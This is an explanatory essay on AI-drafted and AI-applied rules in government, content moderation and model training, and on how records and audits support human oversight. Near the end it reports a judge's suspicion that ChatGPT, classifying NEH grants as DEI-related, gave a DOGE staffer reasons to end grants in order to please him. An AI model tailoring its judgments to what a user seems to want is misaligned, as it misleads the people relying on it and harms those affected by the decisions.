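# Documenting and explaining machine-generated rules: what it does for human oversight and public trust

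## What is a machine-generated rule, and what does it mean to document, explain or audit one?

A machine-generated rule is a general standard for deciding cases whose content came from an AI system. The system may have drafted the words, learned the standard from past data, or settled it case by case while following a loose instruction. Automated tools of this kind now help to decide matters such as pretrial detention, credit, hiring and tax audits, where an organisation has many cases and wants to treat them consistently and cheaply. One worry is that if nobody records how a rule came about, the officials in charge may be unable to check it, and the people living under it may have no good grounds for trusting it. The usual remedies are documentation, explanation and audit, which are different things, though people often ask for one when they need another.

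### Three ways a machine can make a rule

The easiest kind of machine-generated rule to picture is text drafted by a language model (a system that writes text in reply to instructions). An official asks the model for a federal regulation, or a manager asks it for a policy on remote working, and the reply goes into force after some editing. Suppose the office policy requires two days' notice before a day at home. Everyone on the staff can read that requirement, but nobody can tell from the text whether the two days came from the manager's instructions, another firm's handbook in the model's training data, or no particular source.

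Programmers produce a learned rule by giving an algorithm records of past cases with known outcomes. The algorithm searches for a pattern that fits the records, and that pattern is then used to decide new cases or to help someone decide them. Many learned rules are too big to read. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) calls such rules "inscrutable" because they are so numerous and interdependent that a person can't understand them by inspecting them.

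Some standards exist only in a prompt and in the model's response to it. Suppose a benefits office instructs a language model to mark the claims that need a closer look, and sends those claims to its investigators. Nobody has written down what makes a claim need a closer look. The standard can change when someone rewords the prompt or the supplier swaps the model, and the office might not think it has a rule at all. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* describes a wider class of such standards in US government: software design choices that determine the outcome of many cases without the public notice and comment that administrative law requires.

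These mix in practice. An agency could use machine learning to work out what a safety threshold should be and then have its lawyers write an ordinary regulation that uses that number.

### A rule anyone can read

One learned rule is short enough to memorise. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, printed it as a sample of what their algorithm, CORELS, produces. It predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend within two years. The user goes down the lines and stops at the first one that fits:

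1. A man aged 18 to 20: predict re-arrest.
2. Anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences: predict re-arrest.
3. Anyone with more than three prior offences: predict re-arrest.
4. Everyone else: predict no re-arrest.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, remarks that this looks like a rule of thumb somebody made up without data, though it is a full machine learning model. She compares it with COMPAS, a commercial risk score widely used in US courts, which takes more than 130 inputs and whose formula is a trade secret. In tests by Angelino and colleagues, CORELS lists got 66.5% of unseen cases right and COMPAS got 66.0%. Neither result is impressive, since predicting "no" for everybody would have scored about 54%. Human experts built COMPAS from surveys, and Rudin thinks it would be perfectly readable if its owner released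 it. A human-made rule can therefore be more opaque than a machine-made one.

The list predicts re-arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a 30-year-old man with three. Anyone can check both results in seconds. But nobody can tell from the four lines why the teenager counts as the greater risk, or why sex matters at 20 but not at 21.

What answer there is lies in choices the researchers made. CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of this sum:

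share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules in the list

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. The team set it at 0.005 for the comparison with COMPAS, so adding a rule was worthwhile only if it cut the error by at least half a percentage point, or about 31 people in a training set of 6,217. CORELS can also prove that no other list scores better. That proof justifies the list only to someone who already accepts the sum of error and penalties as the right measure, and this sum treats wrongly flagging a harmless person as exactly as bad as failing to flag a dangerous one.

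The researchers also chose the age bands. The data came from the news organisation ProPublica, which had grouped people as under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The researchers divided the younger ages more finely; with the original groups, the algorithm could not have produced a rule about men aged 18 to 20. They then trained the algorithm ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the records for testing. The prediction for a 24-year-old man with two prior offences depended a good deal on which records were held back, with about seven of the resulting lists predicting no re-arrest and about three predicting re-arrest.

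The printed list does not mention race, and a reader cannot tell whether its makers never considered it or considered it and dropped it. In fact, they offered it to the algorithm, found that no optimal list used it, and left it out of most later runs. The meaning of "re-arrest" is also unclear, since the data record new criminal charges while Rudin's version of the list uses the word "arrest". The original paper warns that CORELS models "cannot be used for policy-making", because they are not causal and do not account for the costs of right and wrong predictions. That warning is in a section on related work, so anyone who copied only the four-line list would omit it.

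Selbst and Barocas make the general point that making a rule readable doesn't explain why the rule is what it is. People tend to fill that gap with intuition. Young men do get into trouble, so the first line feels right and the reader moves on. Intuition helps people catch absurd rules, but it also leads them to accept false patterns that match what they already believed.

### Explanation, documentation and audit

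Explaining a decision means showing how a rule and the facts of a case produced the outcome, while explaining a rule means giving the reasons for adopting it over the alternatives. Telling the 19-year-old "you are a man between 18 and 20" fully explains the decision but does not explain the rule. Stanford Rewired's *Here's How to Build Trust in Algorithms* reports a similar complaint by the philosopher Vredenburgh, that giving someone the reasons for a decision does not show that those were the right criteria to use. An explanation of either kind is faithful if it names what actually produced the output, and unfaithful if it does not.

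Strandburg, in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, uses the administrative law terms "rulemaking" and "adjudication" for the same divide, and argues that the debate has focused on the people who receive decisions and neglected the people who design the criteria. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, makes a similar distinction between "process-based" and "outcome-based" explanations. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because a process-based explanation shows that an organisation followed good practice when it built and ran a system, and an organisation could show that in detail without saying why the cut-off is 20.

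Documentation means keeping a record of how the rule was made: the model, the instructions, the sources, the outputs, the changes people made and the tests they ran. An explanation is an argument that somebody can compose afterwards, and the record lets others check it. Selbst and Barocas use credit scoring to illustrate what belongs in the record. A lender that wants to maximise profit will train its model to predict profit per applicant, while one that wants to avoid losses will train its model to predict default. They want the record to show that choice, the options the developers turned down, and what staff do with the score. The use of the score matters because two lenders can have the same model but apply different rules. One lender may reject every applicant above a 50% risk of default, while a credit union may send everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer.

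An audit is a check of a system or rule against a stated standard by someone who did not make it. It can find problems that reading the rule would not reveal. The lists in the COMPAS comparison use age, sex and prior offences and never mention race, yet Angelino and colleagues found that they raise false alarms about black defendants far more often than about white ones, much as COMPAS does. They suggest that the cause may be age and criminal history, which differ between the groups in the Broward data. Their test was not an audit, because they were checking their own work and had set no limit that would count as failing. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) explains that outsiders matter because, when developers supply the information, judge it and decide what to do about it, they have a conflict of interest and no outside body can force a change.

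### Who needs which

If a county wanted to use the four-line list to help decide who stays in jail before trial, the official adopting it would need both an explanation of the rule and its documentation before signing. She would need to know about the equal weighting of errors, the age bands and the warning against policy use, because she would have to answer for those choices. She would also need to judge whether the criteria will hold up in unusual cases, which Strandburg lists among the tasks that an inscrutable tool makes harder.

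The reviewer, who looks at each prediction and can depart from it, needs an explanation of the decision and some idea of what the rule ignores. COMPAS, for example, does not consider how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. The omission would be obvious if the rule were four lines on a card.

A court may have to review the rule, a single decision, or both. When a US federal agency makes a rule, the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to publish the proposal, consider comments and give reasons, and a court can strike the rule down as "arbitrary and capricious". *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, considers how that test should work when machine learning has shaped the rule. To review a single decision, a court needs a record of what caused it. *The Automated Administrative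 State* (2020) recounts how programmers built mistaken rules into US benefits systems, which then cut people off without explanation. Claimants struggled to challenge the cuts because the systems kept no audit trail showing the reasons for them.

The person affected mostly wants to know about his own case. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) gives two typical questions, whether the treatment was fair and what to do differently next time. An explanation will not help the 19-year-old much with the second, because all he can do is wait to turn 21. But a 22-year-old with one prior offence, whom a clerk has wrongly credited with two, can spot the error at once if someone shows him the line that was applied to him.

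The public first needs to know that the rule exists. A Biden White House framework, now available only in archived form, listed notice that a system is in use separately from plain-language documentation of how it works and from explanations of outcomes. Citizens then need the reasons for the rule and some assurance that an outsider has tested it. Few of them will read the full record, but journalists and advocates might.

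### Oversight, trust and the two hypotheses

Human oversight is the ability of responsible people to understand, question, correct and stop what a system does. It requires all four, so a reviewer who understands a bad rule but has no power to depart from it is not providing oversight. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* discusses a similar idea in US bank regulators' guidance on financial models. The regulators asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critics with the skill to find faults and the independence and standing to get them fixed.

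Oversight can fail even when reviewers have the power to intervene, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The ICO also describes the opposite fault, relying too little on a system out of distrust. Automation bias shows in how often reviewers accept wrong outputs. A high overall rate of agreement with the machine does not prove it, since the machine may be right most of the time.

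The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude people take towards a person, an institution or a system, while trustworthiness is a quality its object has or lacks regardless of how anyone feels about it. Trust is warranted when it rises and falls with how trustworthy its object is. On this view, more trust is not an achievement in itself. The ICO recommends explaining the fairness of a system as a way to increase people's confidence in it, but this does people a disservice if the system is unfair.

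The claim that undocumented machine-generated rules weaken oversight and public trust combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. For example, a record that openly lists a rule's many known faults might help overseers but reduce public trust.

The oversight hypothesis is that when a machine-generated rule comes without an adequate record, the people responsible for it find and correct fewer of its errors than they would with one. The clearest evidence against it would be an experiment in which two groups of reviewers check the same flawed rule, one group with the record and one without, and both catch the same share of the flaws. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2019) proposes that agencies reserve a random set of cases for people to decide by hand and compare the results with the machine's. If that comparison exposed bad rules just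 as well when nobody knew how the rules were made, this would also count against the hypothesis, because the record would look much less necessary. If human-written rules with equally thin records escaped correction just as often, the missing record would still be a problem, but the machine would not be the cause.

The trust hypothesis is that people who learn that a rule is machine-made and has no adequate record or explanation trust the rule and its makers less than they would if they had one. Experiments would count against this if they found no difference, or found that people's trust depends almost wholly on whether the outcome favored them. They might also find that an explanation raises trust as much for a bad rule as for a good one. The hypothesis would then be true, but explanation would be useless or harmful as a means to warranted trust. A study that shows people only sound rules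 cannot detect this, however large the rise in trust.

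## Where do AI systems already write rules, and is the public told?

AI-written rules with little documentation already exist in government, on online platforms and in the training of AI systems. Legal standards for openness are highest for government, yet much of what the public knows about AI-written regulation in the United States comes from leaks, lawsuits and reporters.

### Drafting rules at the Department of Transportation

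In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 staff how to write a regulation with Gemini, Google's language model. ProPublica reported the plan a month later, citing internal records and interviews with six staff members. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and staff the rest. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said at a later meeting that Gemini shouldn't need more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Complex rules normally take months and sometimes years.

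Zerzan was willing to give up quality for speed. According to the meeting notes, he said the department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one: "We want good enough." A better argument for speed is that a safety rule that arrives three years late protects nobody in the meantime, and a lawyer gains little by retyping boilerplate. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that it makes sense for agencies to try these tools, though with a lot of skepticism.

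At the demonstration, someone in the audience suggested a topic, the presenter typed in some keywords, and Gemini returned what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a planned rule and invites comments. One staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. Another remembered the presenter calling most of what goes into the preambles of these notices "word salad". But the preamble is where an agency officially explains its reasons for a rule. If Gemini writes it from a few keywords, the published reasons may have little to do with why anyone at the department wanted the rule.

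Several staff members objected, warning that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. DOT rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. The presenter said employees would catch any invented facts, which one employee took to mean that the job would become proofreading. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high school intern do the rulemaking. The department also had fewer people to proofread, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

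DOT had already used AI to draft at least one rule, for the Federal Aviation Administration, according to a staff member briefed on it. The rule was still unpublished in January 2026 and ProPublica did not identify it, so readers of a new aviation rule can't tell whether it is the one AI drafted. How far the practice has spread is also uncertain. Zerzan called DOT the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one attributed the claim to marketing.

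The department is much vaguer in its publications than in its internal meetings. Its strategy for 2026 and 2027, *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, promises "AI-assisted rulemaking" that analyses technical data and public feedback, and software that helps to find outdated rules. It does not mention having a model write the rules. A later department-wide AI policy (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026) is dated 26 August, though its effective date still reads "JULY XX". The policy says that a qualified employee must review and validate AI results used for a final action document. It does not mention rulemaking by name, and it does not require the department to tell the public that AI drafted a particular rule. One official in each part of the department must enforce "AI labeling rules", which the policy does not set out.

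Under the same policy, the department automatically destroys prompts and outputs after seven days. The exception is anything that counts as an official record, which must go into a proper recordkeeping system. Whether material counts depends on what it was for, regardless of whether AI produced it. The instructions that produced a draft rule could therefore survive, but only if someone recognises them as a record and moves them within the week. Otherwise, on Zerzan's 30-day timetable, a prompt from the first day would be gone about three weeks before the draft was ready to leave the department.

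### Deleting rules with AI

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation associated with Elon Musk, proposed using AI to identify regulations to scrap across the whole federal government. The Washington Post's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* described a presentation dated 1 July 2025. A "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool" was to analyse about 200,000 regulations and find those that the law no longer required. DOGE expected to eliminate about 100,000 of them by January 2026, the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration. It also wanted AI to draft the paperwork, which lawyers would then edit.

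The tool had already reviewed rules at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to Dnevni avaz's *Trampova administracija koristi alat umjetne inteligencije kako bi smanjila polovinu saveznih propisa*, a Bosnian account of the Post's reporting. One HUD official said the tool had misread the law several times, marking correct wording as wrong. James Burnham, DOGE's former chief lawyer, defended the approach as a logical way to make real progress on the president's agenda in limited time. A White House spokesman said the work was at an early stage.

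In 2026, the campaigning legal group Democracy Forward obtained HUD documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. The documents describe a tool called SweetREX, named after the DOGE associate Christopher Sweet. According to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), its makers programmed it to look for rules that imposed costs on private enterprises, limited business innovation or used race-based classifications. These criteria are political, and they cover far more than rules the law no longer requires.

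SweetREX would recommend that HUD keep, delete or partly delete each rule, lawyers would review the suggestions, and agency staff would decide. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* quotes instructions to staff that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". Staff who disagreed were to note this in a spreadsheet and give a rationale, but those who accepted a proposed deletion didn't have to explain why. The spreadsheet would therefore record staff's reasons for keeping rules but not for deleting them, even though HUD would have to justify the deletions in public.

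DOGE claimed that SweetREX would cut the time needed for rulemaking by at least 90%, partly by speeding up the review of public comments. The presentation estimated that people needed about 36 hours to review more than 100,000 comments and that the tool would need 2.4 hours. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the 36-hour estimate was "wildly incorrect", since the review often took weeks even for rules the department was rushing. Thirty-six hours is about 1.3 seconds per comment, which is believable only if most of the comments are copies of the same letter or a large team is reading at once.

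The January 2026 deadline has passed, and outsiders cannot tell whether the plan achieved anything at HUD. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that neither those documents nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, shows whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule on SweetREX's advice. HUD omits SweetREX from its public list of AI uses, and its press office did not answer when FedScoop asked whether the agency had deployed the tool.

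Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* shows how much work even this partial picture took. The group sent dozens of requests to more than fifteen agencies for records such as prompts, outputs and test results, and is still waiting for a meaningful response to most of them. On 1 October 2025 it sued four agencies over requests from that June and July about AI in rulemaking (Mintz, 2025). Some of the records it received are hard to interpret. In one HUD email, spreadsheets of proposed deletions are described as the result of "the system's thorough analysis", but the system is not named. Democracy Forward infers that AI was involved because the email turned up in a search for AI records, and suggests that the system may have been SweetREX or the Deregulation Decision Tool. That inference is reasonable, but an adequate record would have made clear whether AI was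 used and which system it was.

### Sorting comments and evidence

Most of the AI use that agencies disclose comes before or after drafting. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses a language model to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). DOT has a similar tool that sorts comments by category and sentiment. One regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is testing a model that summarises comments and drafts replies. The agency already uses machine learning to choose which scientific papers staff look at first when they revise national air quality standards.

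These details about the EPA come from its published list of AI uses, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig examined in *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (National Law Review, 2026). The list has 82 numbered entries, not all of them public, and many are for routine tasks such as scheduling and helpdesk chat. The firm concluded that the EPA's adoption of AI was "much more aspirational than real". The announcements from DOT and DOGE are also mostly statements of what officials would like to happen.

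Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that contractors used to sort comments by photocopying them, cutting them up and filing the pieces by category. He thinks software now does this quickly and rather effectively. But a sorting tool can contain a rule of its own. The EPA plans to use another model to pick out the "substantive material" in comments, and someone or something must decide what counts as substantive. The EPA does not class the tool that drafts replies as high-impact because, it says, the tool's output isn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Even if that is right for each individual reply, the officials who make the decision may never hear of a certain kind of objection if the tool consistently misses it.

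A case from outside rulemaking shows how little of a standard may be written down. In 2025 DOGE staff asked ChatGPT whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities fell under diversity, equity and inclusion, a category officials had marked for elimination. They told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters, which left little room for a reason. The public learned of the prompt only because of a lawsuit over the cancelled grants.

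### Found out by their footnotes

Some officials have used AI without saying so and been discovered because they cited research that does not exist. In 2024 Alaska's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, used a language model to draft a proposed policy on mobile phones in schools. The draft did not mention AI. The Alaska Beacon, a news site, found that several of the academic studies it cited did not exist and asked the department to produce them. Officials then changed the document online, and a spokesman described the false references as placeholders. Bishop said she had used AI only for a first draft and had corrected the errors, but some of the invented material had already reached the state board of education, which voted on the policy.

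In 2025, journalists looked for the research cited in a report that the Norwegian city of Tromsø had published to support its plan to close schools. They could not find many of the sources. The municipality admitted that its staff had used AI on the report, and it put the plan on hold.

In both places, journalists noticed because citations are unusually easy to check against a library catalogue. An invented cost estimate, or a threshold the model picked arbitrarily, can't be checked that way, and it is difficult to reliably detect AI-written prose from its style. The known cases are therefore probably a poor sample of undisclosed use. They over-represent careless officials, and we learn very little from them about careful ones who deleted the bad references first.

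The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a machine-drafted law that contained no such error to reveal its origin. In 2023 a councillor, Ramiro Rosário, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. His colleagues passed it unanimously without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. He told them afterwards, and said he had kept quiet because they might otherwise have refused to consider it. No one has shown the ordinance to be unsound, but the councillors had no chance to ask how it was drafted before they voted, and they would not have known to ask later if Rosário hadn't told them.

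### How a moderation policy becomes a prompt

Online platforms write policies on what users may post, and for years they have paid people to apply them using long internal manuals. A language model can now do some of this work. Someone cuts and rearranges the policy to suit the model and puts it into a prompt with the post to be judged, and the model returns a label such as "keep" or "remove". *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), a paper by researchers at Spotify, examines what changes when platforms moderate posts this way.

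The main change is that the prompt becomes the rule in force. Suppose a platform's public policy forbids users to insult each other, and the prompt tells the model to remove any comment that "insults another user". Someone writes that only an idiot would buy a certain phone. The model may well keep the comment, since it is not aimed at anybody in the conversation. If an engineer then changes "insults another user" to "contains an insult", the model will probably remove the same comment, even though the public policy has not changed. The engineer may think of the edit as tidying up.

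Human moderators would soften a change like this, because they remember how they handled such comments last week and some would ask whether the new wording was deliberate. A model applies the new wording to every later post until someone changes it again. *Policy-as-Prompt* warns that a model's verdicts can also depend on the structure and formatting of the prompt. Presenting the same policy as a list instead of a paragraph might therefore change the verdict on some posts, even though no policy team would consider that a change of policy.

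The researchers also worry about pressure in the opposite direction, that platforms may come to prefer policies that are easy for models to apply. Software can apply a ban on certain words more consistently than a ban on cruelty. People would still write the policies, but the model's limits would influence their content.

### Models that write marking schemes for other models

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, something scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A short program can score answers to arithmetic questions but not medical advice, so developers need another way to specify what good medical advice is.

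*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by researchers at the company Scale AI, has a language model write the marking scheme. For each training question, a capable model writes a rubric, which is a list of things a good answer should contain or avoid, with a weight for each. It works from a reference answer, so some expert knowledge goes in at the start. A second model then checks the trainee's answer against the list. In the simplest version the score is:

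score = total weight of the criteria the answer meets ÷ total weight of all the criteria

In an invented example, a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child. The rubric might give 5 points for asking the child's weight, 3 for stating the maximum daily dose and 1 for saying when to see a doctor. An answer that does only the last two scores 4/9, or 0.44. If the model that wrote the rubric had weighted the three criteria equally, the same answer would have scored 0.67, and training would have pushed the trainee less strongly to ask about weight. The model made a medical judgment when it decided how many points each criterion was worth.

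One rubric is easy to read, but a training run can use thousands, each for a different question, and the trained model's habits come from all of them together. The researchers also tried giving the judging model the whole rubric and having it produce one overall score. This makes even the weights uncertain, because the judging model determines how much each item counts.

Other work infers principles from judgments. Developers often record which of two answers people preferred, but not why. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a language model suggest principles that might explain the choices, such as a preference for shorter answers. The method groups similar suggestions, removes duplicates, and tests how well a model following each remaining principle can reproduce the original choices. The principles that do well form a short "constitution". This can reveal, for example, that raters rewarded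 confidence over accuracy. But different lists may fit the same choices about equally well, so a good fit doesn't prove that the raters had these principles in mind. If a developer then uses the list to train another model, that model is trained on rules that are only a guess about what people wanted.

Developers publish some of the standards they train towards. OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are long documents about how the models should behave. Neither company publishes the full set of rubrics and grading prompts behind its training, so outsiders can't check whether the detailed criteria match the stated aims.

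### What an outsider can find out

Someone affected by a federal regulation can read its full text, whether a person or an AI system drafted it, and can request the records of how it was made. But Democracy Forward's experience suggests that getting those records may take a lawsuit and a year of waiting, and a prompt that DOT purged after seven days will no longer be available.

A platform's users have less information, because the text they can read may not be the text used to decide their case. They can post something and see whether it stays up, but that tests only one post against the prompt in use that day, and the result may be out of date by the following week. Freedom of information law generally doesn't give them a right to see a private company's prompts either.

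Outsiders can put as many questions as they like to a publicly released AI model, so they can test it far more thoroughly than they could a benefits office or a moderation queue. A patient researcher could establish that a model rarely asks a child's weight before suggesting a dose. But she could not tell from the answers whether a training rubric undervalued that question, whether no rubric mentioned it, or whether the habit came from another part of training. The developer could check, if it had kept the rubrics.

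## What happens to human oversight when a rule comes without a record?

When a rule has no record behind it, the people responsible for it can get stuck at several points between noticing a problem and fixing it. Take the benefits office described earlier, which uses a language model to mark claims for investigation. Suppose the model has started to mark nearly every claim from people who lodge in someone else's home. To put this right, the head of the office has to do five things:

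1. See that there is a rule. All she gets is a list of claims to investigate, which looks much like the lists her staff used to make. She may not realise that the model is deciding what counts as suspicious.
2. Test it. With the prompt and the model, she could try two invented claims that differ only in whether the claimant is a lodger. With past inputs and outputs, she could count how often the model picked lodgers.
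3. Trace the error to its source. The cause could be a phrase in the prompt, a new version of the model or bad address data, and each needs a different repair.
4. Find out who is responsible. Someone wrote the prompt and someone decided to rely on the answers, and they may work for different organisations.
5. Correct it. Besides changing the prompt, she has to find the people her staff have already investigated for no good reason. For that she needs to know which version of the rule handled which claim.

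These steps depend on each other only loosely. For example, a judge can forbid an office to use a rule that nobody has managed to test. Correcting a rule also requires authority, which a record cannot provide.

### One machine-generated rule and three comparisons

Three American cases and one Australian case show what happens to oversight when a rule comes without a record, but only one of the four involves a machine-generated rule. In April 2025 DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US agency that funds work in subjects such as history and philosophy. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the federal ruling against the government, describes how DOGE chose the grants.

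NEH staff had already rated the agency's recent grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox, one of two DOGE staff assigned to the agency, then looked for more DEI-related grants among those the staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked whether it related "at all" to DEI. He didn't define DEI, so ChatGPT supplied much of the content of the standard, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Fox also searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", but he had written that rule himself.

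Between the school years 2011–12 and 2015–16, "value-added" scores made up a significant part of teachers' evaluations in Houston's school district, according to Education Week (2017), and the district could dismiss teachers because of them. The scores estimate how much a teacher has raised pupils' test results, and they came from EVAAS, a system owned by a private company, the SAS Institute. From 2016, Arkansas used an algorithm to set how many hours of help at home it would give disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme used tax records to accuse people on benefits of owing the government money.

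People designed the rules in Houston, Arkansas and Australia, and computers applied them, so these cases are evidence about machine-generated rules only by analogy. The analogy works well for a teacher or an official faced with a number that nobody will explain, but less well for someone trying to reconstruct where a rule came from. If the record of a human-made rule is missing, a lawyer can question its designers under oath about what they meant. When lawyers questioned Fox under oath, he could tell them what he had typed but not what ChatGPT took DEI to mean. Someone could ask ChatGPT the same questions again, but OpenAI has replaced the models behind it since March 2025, so the new answers would be weak evidence about the old ones.

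### Seeing the rule

The acting head of the NEH, Michael McDonald, did not know there was a ChatGPT standard to oversee. Fox gave him spreadsheets with a column headed "DEI Rationale", and nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the entries. He later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end.

The people who lost their grants knew even less. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters and typed McDonald's signature on them. One version gave several reasons, including that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms, but it mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. A historian who received it could not have argued that her project had nothing to do with DEI, because she had no way to know that her grant had been judged on that basis.

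Arkansas published a notice about its new rule, but in May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, found that the notice did not describe the "specific nature and significance" of the change in how the state assessed people, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' own page, *Court Ordered Information*. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the patients, reports in *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) that a federal judge ruled that year that the state had given inadequate notice of the change.

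The patients noticed the change anyway, because their hours fell. In one lawsuit they said the algorithm had cut their care by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban, said about half of the people eligible for the programme had lost hours, according to KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*. Before 2016, younger recipients could get up to 56 hours a week, so a 43% cut from that maximum would leave about 32. Patients needed a record to find out whether such cuts were mistakes or what the formula's designers intended.

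Most of the errors in the hypothetical benefits office would be harder to see. A lodger who is investigated has no reason to think other lodgers are too, and a claimant the model wrongly passes over will never complain.

### Testing it

Houston's teachers knew about the scoring system but could not check its results. SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and would not share them with the teachers or even the district, Courthouse News Service reported. The district had nevertheless announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated as ineffective. SAS presumably had good records of its method, but because they were secret, they were no more useful to anyone in Houston than missing records would have been.

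The district could still have done some testing without them. One complaint was that the scores disadvantaged teachers of certain groups, including pupils still learning English and high achievers. The district had the scores and knew who taught which classes, so it could have compared the groups itself. Tests like this need only a rule's outputs and some facts about the people it was applied to. They can show that one group does worse, but not whether the formula or the teaching is the cause.

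Once outsiders could read the NEH spreadsheets, they could easily run the same kind of test. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because recognising their service was in line with "the principles of DEI". It answered "No" for a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss books about war, because it "focuses on veterans". It also answered "Yes" for a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" exhibition, and for the preservation of old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. Someone who didn't know how a language model works could have seen that something was wrong after an hour with the spreadsheet.

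### Tracing the error and finding who is responsible

In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, Judge Stephen Smith (2017) noted that a teacher's score could be wrong for many reasons, from data-entry mistakes to glitches in the computer code (quoted in the AI Incident Database). A teacher with a low score could not tell whether it came from a clerk's mistake, a software fault or a bad year in the classroom. Smith treated this as a conflict between a company's trade secrets and the constitutional right to due process. He allowed the teachers to go forward with their claim that they had been denied a fair procedure. To do so, he did not need to find that any particular score was wrong, which the teachers could hardly have proved.

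In the NEH case, the government at first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision. They did not show how anyone had selected the grants, who had applied the criteria or what information they had looked at. In December 2025, more than eight months after the terminations, McMahon ruled that she could not properly review the decision from those documents. The government then produced about 3,700 more, including the ChatGPT material. That material was available largely because Fox had pasted ChatGPT's answers into his working spreadsheets. Under the Department of Transportation's seven-day rule, his questions from March 2025 could have disappeared before the first lawsuit began on 1 May.

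McMahon ruled on the terminations once before this evidence arrived and once after, so comparing the two rulings gives a rough idea of what the record added. In the first, she found that the grantees were likely to win on free speech and suspended the terminations, but she was not convinced that they were likely to prove DOGE had acted without legal authority. In the second, drawing on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, she found that DOGE had made the decisions in McDonald's place and that no law allowed it to. The plaintiffs also won on a claim they had added, of discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and religion. She permanently blocked the terminations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because the lawyers also had several more months to develop their arguments. Still,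 the fuller record seems to have mattered more for establishing who was responsible than for getting the terminations suspended.

The government's lawyers also tried to distance DOGE from ChatGPT, arguing that Fox had only used it to bring out context in the grant descriptions. McMahon summed up this defence as "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" and rejected it, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason. Without the prompts and spreadsheets, the lawyers' account would have been much harder to disprove.

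Even this record doesn't show why ChatGPT answered as it did. The words "at all" may have made the question too broad, or ChatGPT may have interpreted DEI very loosely. McMahon suspected that it inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to end grants, and supplied them to please him. Someone would have to rerun the descriptions on the same version of the model with differently worded questions to decide between these explanations.

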